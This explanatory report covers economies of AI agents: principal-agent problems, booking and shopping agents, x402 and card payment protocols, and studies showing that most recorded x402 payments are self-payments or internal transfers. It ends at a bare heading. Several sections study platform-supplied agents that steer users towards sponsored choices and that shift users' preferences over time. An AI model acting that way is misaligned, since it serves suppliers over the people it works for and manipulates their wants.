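# Economies of AI agents: how they trade, own resources and influence what people want

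## What an economy of AI agents is

An economy of AI agents is a set of markets in which AI systems look for goods, negotiate terms and make payments on behalf of people and firms. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal someone gave it. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. A price-comparison site is not an agent, because it returns a list and leaves the rest to the shopper. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, illustrates the difference with two research tools. Google Scholar automates retrieval, but an economist who uses it does all the reasoning herself. Google's Deep Research takes a request in plain words, searches the web repeatedly, evaluates the results and assembles a report without anyone approving the steps in between. A system like that can take part in a market if it has a shopping list and a way to pay.

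Economists care about AI agents because they could lower transaction costs, which are the time, effort and money that people spend on finding a partner, agreeing on terms and enforcing a deal. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these costs explain much about why firms exist and how large they grow. Most of these costs come from human work. If software can do the same work for pennies, some trades that weren't worth the effort before become worthwhile, and firms may start buying some services on the market that they now handle in-house.

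Economies of AI agents vary greatly in how separate they are from the human economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another, and calls the ease with which money and shocks pass between those markets and the human economy "permeability". The possibilities range from a closed market with its own currency to agents buying things in existing shops with existing money, where there is practically no boundary.

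### The principal-agent problem

Economists used the word "agent" long before software agents existed. A lawyer, a broker and an estate agent all act for someone else, usually know more than that person does, and have interests of their own. They may therefore not do what is best for that person, which economists call the principal-agent problem.

If an estate agent is selling a $300,000 house in the United States, one more week on the market might bring an offer $11,100 higher. The owner typically pays a 6 percent commission, which the buyer's agent and the seller's agent split, and each passes about half of their share to their firm. That leaves the seller's agent with about 1.5 percent. By waiting, the owner would gain $10,434 after commission, while the agent would gain about $167, which has to cover another week of work. The agent could therefore recommend taking today's offer without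 being dishonest, because they have little to gain by waiting.

The economists Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson checked what estate agents do when the house is their own. They examined 98,000 sales in suburban Chicago, about 3,300 of them of homes that agents owned. According to NBER's *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?* (2005), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the agents' own homes stayed on the market almost 10 days longer than comparable houses and sold for about 3.7 percent more. The gap was 4.3 percent where houses varied a lot and 2.3 percent where they were nearly identical, so that any owner could look up what the neighbours got. It also shrank during the 1990s as the internet spread. Clients who knew more lost less. (Levitt and Syverson add that the commission may still be worth paying for the other things estate agents do.)

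The problem still arises in two ways with AI agents, even though they have no commission to protect and we need not assume they have any use for money.

Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares the designer of an AI system to someone drafting a contract. Neither can write down in advance what they would want in every case, so the agent pursues an approximation of what its designer wants. How bad the approximation is depends on the task. Shahidi and colleagues point out that a home seller wants a high price and a quick sale, which is easy to convey, while a buyer cares about the commute, the schools, the layout, the neighbourhood and many other things. Selling should therefore be easier to delegate than buying.

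The company that supplies an agent can also create a conflict of interest, much as an estate agent's commission does. Hardly anyone will build their own agent, so most people will use one from a company that may also take money from sellers. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* describes a shopper who saves hours of work and likes the price, but can't tell whether the agent had an incentive to promote sponsored products.

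### One purchase, four arrangements

Suppose a traveller wants a week in a quiet hotel by the sea.

In the familiar arrangement, a traveller searches a booking site herself and stops when she gets tired of it. The site controls what she sees first, which option is already selected and how prominently the page warns her that only two rooms remain.

Now she gives the job to her own agent, asking for somewhere quiet, near the beach, in June, for under $1,500. The agent can read far more listings than she would, and may be less swayed by a page designed to catch a human eye. But there is a new risk that its idea of "quiet" differs from hers. The hotel's side has barely changed. Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues at Microsoft Research observed in *The Agentic Economy* (2025) that agents of this kind mostly worked by imitating a person who points and clicks. They could ask only what the web form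 allowed, and sites that depended on advertising had good reason to keep them out.

In a third arrangement, she has no agent of her own and chats with the booking site's agent. Amazon's Rufus and Expedia's Romie are agents of this kind. Shahidi and colleagues call them "bowling-shoe" agents, because the venue supplies them, and contrast them with "bring-your-own" agents. A bowling-shoe agent requires no setup from her and has access to data and tools that an outside agent lacks. But its principal is the platform, and it may steer her, which means moving her towards a choice that serves someone else, in this case the platform. It may also never consider a room listed elsewhere. On her screen, this can look exactly like the previous arrangement, because in both she types what she wants and an assistant finds it.

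Finally, in agent-to-agent trade, agents act on both sides. Her agent can ask questions that the booking form doesn't cover, and the hotel's agent can offer terms that aren't listed on its website. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two travellers whose agents want the same room on the same date. The agents bid, one gives way, and the other pays it. The agent that gave way can later spend that credit on something its user cares about more. Two human strangers wouldn't haggle over this, because it would take more time and effort than the room was worth to either of them. It might be worthwhile for agents if their payment protocols can handle very small sums.

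The traveller can no longer easily inspect the negotiation, because it takes place between two programs. Her agent may also be allowed to talk to only some hotels, even though it could talk to any of them. Rothschild and colleagues distinguish the technical ability to communicate freely from permission to do so, and warn that large suppliers may confine their agents to "walled gardens" like today's app stores. In 2025 they found few public agents designed to deal with other agents. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026), a survey of the protocols, describes agents that use and provide services under explicit governance as a more likely near-term prospect than fully autonomous machine commerce.

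### Spending, controlling and owning

People say that an agent "has money" in three quite different situations, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The hotel booking is a case of spending, in which the agent uses its principal's money for a purpose and within a limit that the principal chose. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) states the governing rule as "capability is not authority": being able to make a payment does not give software permission to make it. A firm should know which wallet its agent can reach, how much the agent may transfer and to whom, and how to revoke its permission. The firm stays legally accountable throughout. The agent's authority comes entirely from the account holder, but even in this simple case the law has not settled whether she may choose an automated agent to operate her account, according to *Delegation Rights* (2026). *Law at the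 Speed of AI* (2026) reports that some banks have begun to block other companies' agents from customer accounts because the banks cannot tell what the customer authorised.

An agent can also control money that belongs to someone else. Hadfield and Koh quote a test proposed by the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, in which an agent must turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The agent would decide what to stock, what to charge and when to cut its losses. The principal would own all the money but might approve none of these decisions. If things went badly, the principal could plead that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, and Hadfield and Koh note that few legal systems hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the case of an agent that keeps operating after its owner dies.

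AI agents do not have legal title to property. A human being can hold property, open a bank account and sign a contract because the state recognises them as a person. *The Agent Economy* (2026) points out that machine agents have no such standing, and that putting one inside a shell company or a trust still leaves it dependent on human directors or beneficiaries. Governments have shown little interest in changing this, and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) recounts that the European Union has withdrawn its proposal for "electronic personhood". Hadfield and Koh explain that for an agent to own things and be liable for its own debts, it would need assets in its own name, under its own control, and within reach of a court that wanted to seize them. Part of the reason for letting an agent own assets would be that a court could then take them away.

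So an agent could manage a fortune, and move prices with it, while owning nothing.

### Changing a choice, a belief or a preference

The booking site's assistant could change the traveller's choice, her beliefs or her preferences. If it lists a partner hotel first and she takes it because she is in a hurry, it has changed her choice. She may still think the other hotel was quieter, and she still likes quiet. If it tells her that the other hotel has building work next door, it has changed a belief. That helps her if the information is true and misleads her if it is false, but her taste stays the same either way. If after two years of its suggestions she has come to like big, noisy resorts, and would pick one unprompted and knowing all the facts, that is a preference shift, a lasting change in what she wants.

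A rough test is to remove the ranking, correct any false information, and see what she chooses. Choices that stay the same probably reflect her preferences. But habits also persist, and tastes drift on their own, so a serious study needs a comparison group.

The philosophers Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff make much the same distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They separate preference changes that come from changes in belief from changes in a person's basic evaluations. Someone who buys fluoride toothpaste to prevent cavities may well stop buying it if they stop believing it works. But a person can tire of one mustard and start to like another without learning anything new about mustard.

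Influencing behaviour is hard to separate from influencing preferences, though. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, stress that behaviour shapes preferences as well as resulting from them, so a platform that only meant to change what people click on may also change what they like. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points out that software could distort what someone wants now but alter their behaviour only much later, when a regulator who watches behaviour would already have missed the cause.

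### Why economists take wants as given

Most economic theory leaves no room for any of this, because it takes people's preferences as given and asks what they will do at given prices and incomes. Stigler and Becker (1977) gave the classic defence of this approach in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes"). They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everybody. Their argument was mostly about method. They held that a change in taste doesn't explain a change in buying, since any change in buying could be accounted for that way, and that economists should keep looking for a hidden change in price or income.

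They applied this even to advertising. In their model a household does not want a product for itself. It wants something the product helps to produce, such as prestige. Write *x* for the amount of the product, *A* for advertising, and *g*(*A*) for the prestige that the buyer thinks each unit yields. Then

Z = g(A) · x

is the prestige obtained, and if the product costs *p*, each unit of prestige costs *p*/*g*(*A*). Say a $200 pair of shoes yields 2 units, at $100 each. A campaign that doubles *g* brings the price of prestige down to $50, and people buy more shoes. Nobody's tastes have moved. Stigler and Becker aimed this squarely at John Kenneth Galbraith, who held that the central function of advertising was to create desires, and the profession largely went with them.

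Their claim was weaker than its reputation suggests. They offered it as a working hypothesis to be judged by its results, and said it could not be proved directly. They also let *g* include whatever the buyer believes, "correctly or incorrectly", so a seller can deceive buyers without changing their tastes.

Economists use preferences to predict what people will buy, and often also to judge whether a trade left people better off. That judgment is reliable only if preferences stay fixed. Suppose the traveller values a week at the resort at $1,000 and the price is $1,200, so she declines. After a year of the assistant's suggestions, she values it at $1,500 and books. She is $300 better off by her new tastes and $200 worse off by her old ones. Economists usually count the $300 gain, because they go by her tastes when she pays. A seller whose software can raise her valuation can therefore create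 satisfied customers by changing their tastes, and good reviews and repeat bookings will seem to confirm that those customers are better off.

A music teacher also changes what people like, and nobody objects. Franklin and colleagues therefore consider what people want to want, and how they would like their wants to form. This distinguishes the pupil, who signed up to have her taste changed, from the traveller, who did not. The approach is harder to apply if the software can also change these higher-order wants.

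*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that treating a person's wants as fixed does little harm in a single short encounter. That assumption is harder to defend when someone consults an assistant every day for years and it adapts to each reply, because the assistant may change what the person wants. Experiments are needed to find out whether such assistants shift lasting wants, and by how much.

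### Four views of where this leads

Optimists expect agents to make markets work better for people. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works at Amazon, expect a tireless buyer's agent to reduce the effort and expense of searching and bargaining, and to leave less profit for firms that rely on confusing contracts. They call the net effect on welfare an open empirical question.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind want to design agent markets before they grow, with safeguards, identity checks and rules for sharing out resources. They think an agent economy is on course to arise by accident, with hardly any barrier around it, so a crash among agents could spread to everyone else.

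A third group expects companies to use agents to steer their users. The company that supplies an agent sits between the buyer and every seller, so sellers will pay it to favor their products. Rothschild and colleagues think some form of paid ranking is very likely wherever a few intermediaries dominate. In the stronger version of this view, companies influence what people want as well as what they choose.

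The last view is that agents will eventually own resources and that the law should allow this, if only so that people can sue an agent whose owner has disappeared. Opponents want every agent tied to a human or a company that is responsible for it.

Optimists and people who fear that agents will steer their users largely agree about what the technology can do. They disagree about who will choose the agent and whether a user could tell a loyal agent from a disloyal one. People who want the market designed before agents trade in it doubt that anyone can repair a fast, crowded market after it has failed, while optimists would expect competition and ordinary regulation to catch up. The dispute over ownership is about who should pay when an agent does damage that nobody ordered. All these disagreements depend on whether the market serves wants that people already have or helps to create them.

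## How agents pay, and how much they trade today

Those four views are mostly forecasts, but agents already make some payments, and one of the systems they use publicly records every payment made through it. Analysts have counted these payments, and their totals range from large to almost nothing.

### One payment, step by step

In 1997 the engineers building the web reserved an error code, 402 or "Payment Required", for a time when paying for web pages would be routine. According to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, such payments never became routine because fixed card fees made payments under a dollar uneconomic, and websites turned to advertising. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase revived the code as x402, an open protocol that lets software pay for a web request when making it.

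Suppose the traveller's agent wants to read a local news page to find out whether there is building work next to a hotel. Firecrawl, a company that fetches web pages for software, charges one cent per query, according to Levine, in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*. Cloudflare's *x402* describes how such a payment works:

1. The agent asks Firecrawl's server for the page.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms, which are the price, the token it accepts, the payment network and the address to pay.
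3. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer that amount to that address, and repeats its request with the signature attached.
4. The server usually hands the signature to a facilitator, a third-party service that checks it and submits the transfer to a blockchain, which is a shared public ledger.
5. The server sends the page, along with a confirmation of the payment.

Payments are nearly always in USDC, a stablecoin worth one US dollar. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain intelligence firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) found that USDC made up 99.6 percent of payments by value. The facilitator pays gas, the small network fee for adding a transfer to a blockchain, but never holds the buyer's money. The agent needs a wallet containing USDC, but doesn't need a Firecrawl account, a card or a subscription.

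When a cent is paid for a web page, the blockchain records the transfer from one address to another, but not whether the page arrived, who owns either address, or whether an AI model was involved in the request. A ten-line script can make the same payment without an AI model.

### Cards, mandates and spending caps

The agent would more likely pay for the hotel room itself by card. Card systems were designed for purchases that a person decides to make, so the card networks and technology companies have been adding ways to prove that a person gave an agent permission to buy.

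Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a framework for verifying that a user authorised an agent's purchases. The user signs a mandate, a digital record of what the agent may buy, and others can check the purchase against it. ACP, a protocol from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, lets a user complete a purchase inside a conversation with an assistant. Visa's schemes extend its existing fraud checks and authorisation to purchases that an agent starts. Mastercard introduced Agent Pay in 2025 to set out how trusted agents take part in card payments, and followed it in June 2026 with a version for very small and frequent payments. The newer version gives every agent a credential and enforces spending limits in software (Mastercard, 2026).

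Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines* gives the example of a coffee shop that uses an agent to build a website. The agent finds suppliers of photographs, text, a domain name and hosting, and presents a plan with an estimated budget. Once the owner approves the plan and sets a spending limit, the agent buys everything without asking again. Other companies have similar controls. Amazon's cloud business lets customers set budget and time limits on their agents' payments, as EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) reports. Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo have a Machine Payments Protocol. According to Dune, it lets an agent get a limit approved once and then make a series of small payments within it. Visa has contributed a card-based version of the protocol.

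A spending cap limits how much a confused or hijacked agent can lose, but the agent can still spend badly within it. With a $1,500 cap, for example, it could book the traveller a noisy hotel for $1,400.

### Why small payments need a different route

OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security firm, puts the minimum fee for a card payment at about 30 cents. A one-cent query would cost 31 cents by card. On a $1,000 hotel booking that fee hardly matters, and a card gives the traveller an established way to dispute the charge if the hotel isn't as advertised.

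Network fees, known as gas, are a fraction of a cent on the newer blockchains, but that can still be a large share of a tiny payment. Bitquery, a blockchain data firm, calculated in *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) that gas took about a fifth of the typical payment on Coinbase's blockchain, Base, in August 2026. The typical payment there was about six tenths of a cent.

Card companies can get around their own minimum fee by bundling small payments. In Mastercard's new service, the agent pays with signed vouchers that stay off the blockchain, and sellers add them up before asking for settlement. If a seller settled a thousand one-cent vouchers together, a 30-cent fee would be 3 percent of the total. Mastercard guarantees payment because the seller has to deliver before the money arrives.

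The two routes are also starting to merge. Roberts (2026) reports in *AI agents are shopping like never before* that Mastercard built its tool on x402 because the protocol is a format for payment messages, and the money can move by card or stablecoin. Visa expects consumer purchases to stay mostly on cards, payments between programs to use stablecoins, and some jobs to use both.

### The case that agent trade has arrived

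The most optimistic figures come from Chainalysis, a blockchain analytics firm, which published them in October 2026. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the firm counted about 1,500 x402 payments on Base up to the middle of 2025 and more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. Over 87 percent were for less than 10 cents, as one would expect if software were buying data and computing power in small amounts.

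Chainalysis also found that people now put new wallets to use much sooner. In late 2025 the median gap between funding a wallet and paying with it was 73 days, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was only 18 minutes. About 90 percent of the active wallets that qualified for the analysis received another deposit within 30 days, up from roughly 71 percent a year earlier. Grigera Naón thinks this suggests that developers now fund ongoing work instead of one-off experiments. Chainalysis's head of research, Eric Jardine, expects growth to be exponential.

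Large companies are acting as if he is right. Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google are among the 40 members of the foundation that now manages x402. Mastercard's product head, Jorn Lambert, told Roberts that the industry was at "a bit of a turning point", which he credited to consumer agents such as Meta's Muse.

Chainalysis's wallet data fit both a developer who relies on agents and an operator faking activity. An operator with a thousand wallets would also fund them, have them start paying within minutes, and top them up when they ran low. Telling the two apart requires tracing the money after it reaches the seller.

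### Following the money

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, did this for every x402 payment they could identify on Base between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. They found 136,708,672 payments worth $44.1 million. That is close to the Chainalysis total, though the periods differ. Nobody disputes that the transfers took place.

Their first problem was to decide which transfers to count, because nothing on the blockchain marks a payment as x402. The program that runs USDC logs an event whenever someone uses a signed authorisation, but people use those for other things too, and counting every such event gives $772 million. Counting everything that the relaying addresses ever sent gives $42.3 billion, since those addresses also move money for unrelated business. Ling and colleagues therefore counted a payment only if it produced the event and came through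 one of 30 known facilitators. (Bitquery counted the authorisations on five blockchains without a list of facilitators and got $2.59 billion for August 2026 alone. About 88 percent of that went through a single contract that moves USDC between blockchains.)

The blockchain lists the facilitator as the sender, so they treated whoever signed the authorisation as the payer.

They then grouped wallets that seemed to belong to the same person, since one person can open thousands. They linked wallets that got their money from the same source, if that source funded few others, and wallets whose addresses shared a pattern of characters unlikely to occur by chance. They left out exchanges and other services that fund wallets for strangers.

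Finally, they traced what the seller did with the money it received. A facilitator only passes money from buyer to seller, so an ordinary purchase involves no transfer from the seller back to whoever funded the buyer. If the seller does send the money back, someone has added that transfer, and the money has moved in a circle.

Ling and colleagues sorted the payments into three groups:

| Group | What the blockchain shows | Share of payments | Share of value |
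|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group of wallets | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal | Buyer and seller belong to the same linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | The seller is outside any group linked to the buyer | 15.02% | 29.09% |

Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of each other. The rest came from other wallets that paid themselves and from four closed groups of wallets, which moved $779,489 only among their own members.

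The largest internal group had 337 wallets, each of which started with $40 or $50. They made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which sent 98.34 percent of the $415,765 it received back to the wallet that had funded them. The operator's net cost was $6,917, or about a fiftieth of a cent per payment.

Independent trade is worth at most $20.3 million, the combined value of the internal and unattributed payments. Excluding the internal payments lowers that maximum to $12.8 million. The $20.3 million maximum is 108 times the minimum of $187,861, which is what buyers with no visible link to the seller paid for services that Ling and colleagues could name from Coinbase's public catalogue.

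Both ends of the range are less certain than they look. Sellers outside the catalogue may be legitimate businesses, so the true figure could be well above the floor. But the method may also have missed links between wallets, so even part of the $187,861 could be people paying themselves. Ling and colleagues also trained a statistical model on 438 wallets that human reviewers had labelled as real or manufactured. It flagged 87.8 percent of the unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured ones. They treat this only as an estimate, because the reviewers may have thought that automated payments look fake, and a genuine AI agent's payments are automated.

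### What a payment count measures

Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $355,583 in network fees, or 0.26 cents per payment. A second estimate, from a larger sample of fees, is $142,996, or about 0.1 cents per payment. The facilitators paid these fees, so an operator could make a million extra payments with a script and some working capital, nearly all of which the operator got back.

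Services and cryptocurrency projects have reasons to push up the number of payments. Public indexes such as x402scan rank services by how many payments they complete, and some cryptocurrency projects cite payment volume to promote their tokens. Ling and colleagues call the payment count a "Goodhart metric", after the principle that a measure stops being useful once people have a reason to push it up.

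The history of the count fits this explanation better than it fits a growing number of customers. The first big rise, in October 2025, came from a memecoin called PING. Chainalysis noted that people had to pay through x402 to create PING tokens, according to crypto.news' *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*. Between October and December, the number of paying wallets fell from 175,234 to 46,791, while the average wallet's payments rose from 23 a month to 920. The count had its biggest sustained fall when the largest facilitator began charging a fee on 1 January 2026. Some operators were winding down in the same weeks, so the fee may not have been the only cause.

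The number of things for sale is just as easy to inflate. Coinbase's catalogue had 25,163 listings on Base in June 2026, but they led to only 811 payment addresses. Of those, 624 had ever received a payment, and 249 had earned at least $10. When Ling and colleagues contacted the 910 websites behind the listings, 474 still replied with a request for payment.

Analysts who filter out suspicious activity get smaller totals, but their totals also differ. Levine, an investment partner at the venture capital firm a16z crypto, compared three figures for the same 30 days: $24 million from x402's own website, $3 million from a blockchain data company, and $1.6 million after an analyst removed wallets that paid themselves or passed money in circles. Over roughly the first year of x402, the investment firm Keyrock counted $73 million in agent payments, according to OpenZeppelin, while the data firm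 Artemis counted $15 million after similar filtering in the study Visa commissioned.

A small core of sellers do seem to be real. Bitquery found that about 1,300 sellers on Base took ten or more payments in July 2026, and around three quarters of them were still trading in August. Across sellers of all sizes, median earnings in August were $2.50. But frequent payments may not mean that a seller has an established business. One wallet had paid the same address about three times a second for 52 days, 13.2 million times in all, and this measure would count the seller at that address as established.

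### How much of it is agents?

Ling and colleagues asked whether the buyer and seller were independent, but not whether the buyer was an AI agent. Independent trade can also involve ordinary software, such as a shop's script that buys exchange-rate data from an unrelated seller every night. TRM Labs also tried to determine whether the buyer was an AI agent.

Hodge started with $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments across three blockchains since May 2025. He was left with $25.62 million after removing wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from only one or two buyers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers.

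He then applied a loose test and a strict one. A wallet passed the loose test if a facilitator had submitted its payments, and the payments varied in size and averaged under a dollar. To pass the strict test, it also had to maintain this pattern for months, and either appear in a public registry of agents or pay more than one seller. Depending on the test, the wallets that passed accounted for 0.6 to 7.5 percent of the remaining money, or about $154,000 to $1.9 million over some 16 months.

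The requirement that amounts vary makes a big difference here and is open to challenge. Hodge assumes that an agent tries different services while a script keeps buying the same thing at the same price. But an agent that does one job and pays one company a cent each time would fail the test, and Hodge accepts that there may be many such agents. Registration doesn't prove much either, since *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that most entries in the registry were placeholders.

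Even among the payments that pass, most are not trades between agents, because the seller is rarely an agent. Levine found that agents mainly buy developer tools such as web scraping, browser sessions and image generation. A web-scraping service with a fixed price sells like a vending machine, without negotiation.

### Why "internal" does not mean fraudulent

Ling and colleagues call 21 percent of x402 payments fictitious. For another 64 percent, they show only that the money moved within a group of linked wallets, so they do not claim that all 85 percent are fake.

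An honest company could produce the same pattern. Suppose a firm runs AI agents for a thousand customers, who pay it real money by card every month. The firm holds the customers' wallets, funds them all from one account, and meters their use of its service by having each wallet pay a central address. The blockchain would show a thousand wallets with one source of funds paying one address, which then sends the money back to be used again. Ling and colleagues compare such payments to entries in a payment processor's internal ledger. The entries may reflect real business, but nobody would count each one as a new merchant or sale.

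The usual signs of fakery don't help much, because real agents also work automatically, pay the same tiny amount repeatedly and often draw on a shared account. Ling and colleagues did find a difference in timing when they scored how strongly each wallet's activity rose and fell over the day, with 0 meaning a constant rate. The median was 0.79 for customers of the advertised services, 0.12 for wallets in the internal groups and 0.08 for the fictitious ones. So the internal wallets look much more like machines left running than like people at work. But about 7 percent of them had a very strong daily rhythm, and some of those may well have had real people behind them.

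The estimate that 85 percent of the count is fictitious or internal depends partly on the rules for linking wallets. If every group classed as internal on only one kind of evidence were in fact trading independently, the share would fall to 72 percent.

### What would settle it

More blockchain analysis probably won't narrow the range very much, because the missing facts are not on the blockchain.

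Coinbase's facilitator handled about 64 percent of the payments that Ling and colleagues counted, so it may hold account records that show who controls many of the wallets and whether the buyers and sellers are connected. Companies that run wallets for their customers could report how many customers they have and how much those customers pay from outside. An auditor could check these records and figures without publishing anyone's name.

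Payment records also don't show whether the seller delivered anything. A draft posted with the IETF, which sets internet standards, proposes a format for cryptographic receipts for x402 payments, but it is not an adopted standard. Receipts would help only if combined with ownership records, because an operator who pays himself can also write himself a receipt. Bitquery found a small part of Base where a contract holds the buyer's money until the merchant collects it, which at least makes refunds visible. In August 2026, merchants there collected 168,413 payments and refunded 70.

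To count the AI agents among the buyers, one would need records from the companies that run the buyers' software, showing which payments resulted from a model's decision and which from a fixed script.

Card payments may be the largest gap in the data. Analysts have so far counted only payments on public blockchains, so they miss a hotel that an agent books by card. One $300 night is worth as much as 30,000 one-cent queries. Mastercard and Visa could publish the number and value of purchases agents make on their networks. Analysts would learn more about the size of agent trade from those figures than from another hundred million payments on Base.

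## The view that agents will make markets work better for people

Agents don't trade much yet. Optimists think that many otherwise worthwhile deals never happen because arranging them costs more than they are worth, and that agents could cut this cost to almost nothing. Their case depends more on these missing deals than on the trades people already make. The reasoning goes back to two papers by the economist Ronald Coase.

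### Why firms exist and why good deals fail

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why anyone sets up a firm if prices already coordinate production. He answered that using the market has costs, because someone has to find out the prices and negotiate a separate contract for every exchange. An employer replaces these contracts with one, in which a worker agrees to follow instructions, within limits, in return for a wage. A firm keeps growing until handling one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market.

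Coase's reasoning implies that firms will shrink if agents cut the cost of buying by more than the cost of managing, and grow if the reverse is true. Agents could cut the cost of managing because they can schedule, monitor and report inside a firm. Shahidi and colleagues expect the boundary between firms and markets to move a lot.

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, discusses neighbours who harm each other. A London confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor who had built a consulting room against the confectioner's kitchen, and a court ordered the confectioner to stop. Coase pointed out that the two could still make a deal. Suppose the machinery was worth $300 a month to the confectioner, and quiet was worth $200 a month to the doctor. The confectioner could pay the doctor $250 a month to put up with the noise, and both would gain. If the court had ruled for the confectioner,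 the machinery would also have kept running, because the doctor would not have offered the $300 needed to stop it, so the ruling affects only whether the confectioner has to pay.

This works only if bargaining is free, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. He thought these steps were costly enough to prevent many deals. Optimists expect agents to make his assumption much more realistic.

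### Small deals and complicated ones

Suppose a seller values an old lamp at $8 and a buyer values it at $14. A sale would create a gain of $6 for them to share. But if haggling takes $5 worth of each person's time, the total cost of $10 exceeds the gain. At least one of them would lose at any price, so they don't trade. If agents do the haggling for 20 cents each, the pair gain $5.60, which at a price of $11 is $2.80 each.

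Agents can also bargain in ways people wouldn't have the patience for. Shahidi and colleagues imagine them haggling over a summer rental a year and a half ahead and negotiating with many owners at once.

Other deals fail because they are too complicated. A website offers millions of users the same privacy policy because it can't afford to negotiate with each of them. If agents did the negotiating, one user could allow targeted advertising in return for a discount, and another could pay 30 cents more a month to keep her location private.

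Shahidi and colleagues are most interested in markets where people must find a match, such as jobs. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a procedure in which each worker applies to their favourite employer. Employers provisionally keep the best applicants they have room for and reject the others, who then apply to their next choice. This repeats until the rejections stop. At the end, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the match they got. Workers also can't do better by lying about their preferences. But the procedure needs a ranking of every job a worker might take, and nobody wants to rank thousands. An agent could work out the ranking from a description of what the worker likes.

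### Paying the neighbours

Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* extends the argument to pollution, noise and building disputes. (Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) In his main example, a delivery truck's agent plans a route past the home of a child with asthma. Each household's agent asks a fee for diesel fumes, and the child's family asks a higher one, so no official has to decide how bad the fumes are for each family. The truck's agent then compares the total fees along the street with the cost of a detour. If the fees come to $3, it pays them when the detour would cost $5 and takes the detour when it would cost $2.

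Some deals need many people's consent, so any one of them can hold out for a very high payment. For example, a developer might need every homeowner on a street to accept a new building. Krier suggests that the owners form a bargaining club. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these into a single offer. He also suggests that owners who habitually name absurd prices should pay a tax based on the values they claim. At a rate of 1 percent, an owner who valued a house at $10 million would owe $100,000 a year.

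Someone still has to decide who starts with which right. In *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, an interview with Benzell and Fradkin, Krier suggested keeping an 11 p.m. noise curfew but letting neighbours pay each other for exceptions. A neighbour who wants quiet before 11 would pay the person having the party, and a host who wants to continue after 11 would pay the neighbour. Krier would start with the rights people have now and leave changes to democratic politics.

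Krier doesn't think bargaining can replace the state. Courts must enforce the deals, and nobody can bargain with a person who wants to release a pathogen. He suggests vouchers for people who can't afford a good agent. He told Benzell and Fradkin that agents might be good at managing calendars within a couple of years, but that deals about noise would take longer because local councils would have to adopt the system. He also wants to preserve customs such as being a good neighbour, which people might lose if they settled everything with payments.

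Obadia (2026) also adopts this view in a programme thesis for ARIA, a British government research agency, and envisages agents that represent people faithfully. *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* is more sceptical. It supports Krier's aim of helping people coordinate from the bottom up, but argues that he focuses too much on personal agents, since other AI tools could help groups coordinate now.

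### What people give up when they delegate

Shahidi and colleagues point out that people don't enjoy watching software do a task such as compiling a list of gas grills, so they will use agents for the results. An agent might choose better than its user, or choose a little worse but save a lot of effort.

Suppose the traveller from the earlier example would spend three hours finding a hotel, and values her time at $20 an hour. Her agent saves her $60 worth of time but picks a hotel worth $40 less to her than the one she would have found herself. She is still $20 better off, minus whatever the agent costs. So people could sensibly delegate even if their purchases get slightly worse.

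Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to be adopted first where people already pay human agents or rely on big matching platforms, as in housing and job search. These choices take a lot of effort, which agents could reduce. But a small misunderstanding also costs far more when buying a house than when buying a grill.

Many people don't seem to want to make this trade yet. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that only 31 percent of respondents to a *Vogue Business* survey would hand their shopping to an agent, even one familiar with their taste and past purchases. Just 24 percent trusted chatbots' recommendations and summaries, and 72 percent wouldn't share their card details.

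The 31 percent figure is limited evidence because most of the people surveyed had never used AI to help them buy clothes or cosmetics, so many were guessing. Many people also enjoy shopping for clothes, which makes it a poor test of whether they would delegate a chore. A survey about printer ink might produce quite different results. Krier said he would happily let an agent sell his records, but not buy them.

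People seem willing to let AI help them look for products. Sataua cites a 693 percent jump in traffic from AI assistants to retail websites during the 2025 holiday season. Meta's shopping agent, Muse, finds the product and goes through the checkout, but asks the user to approve the total before it pays.

### Hidden valuations

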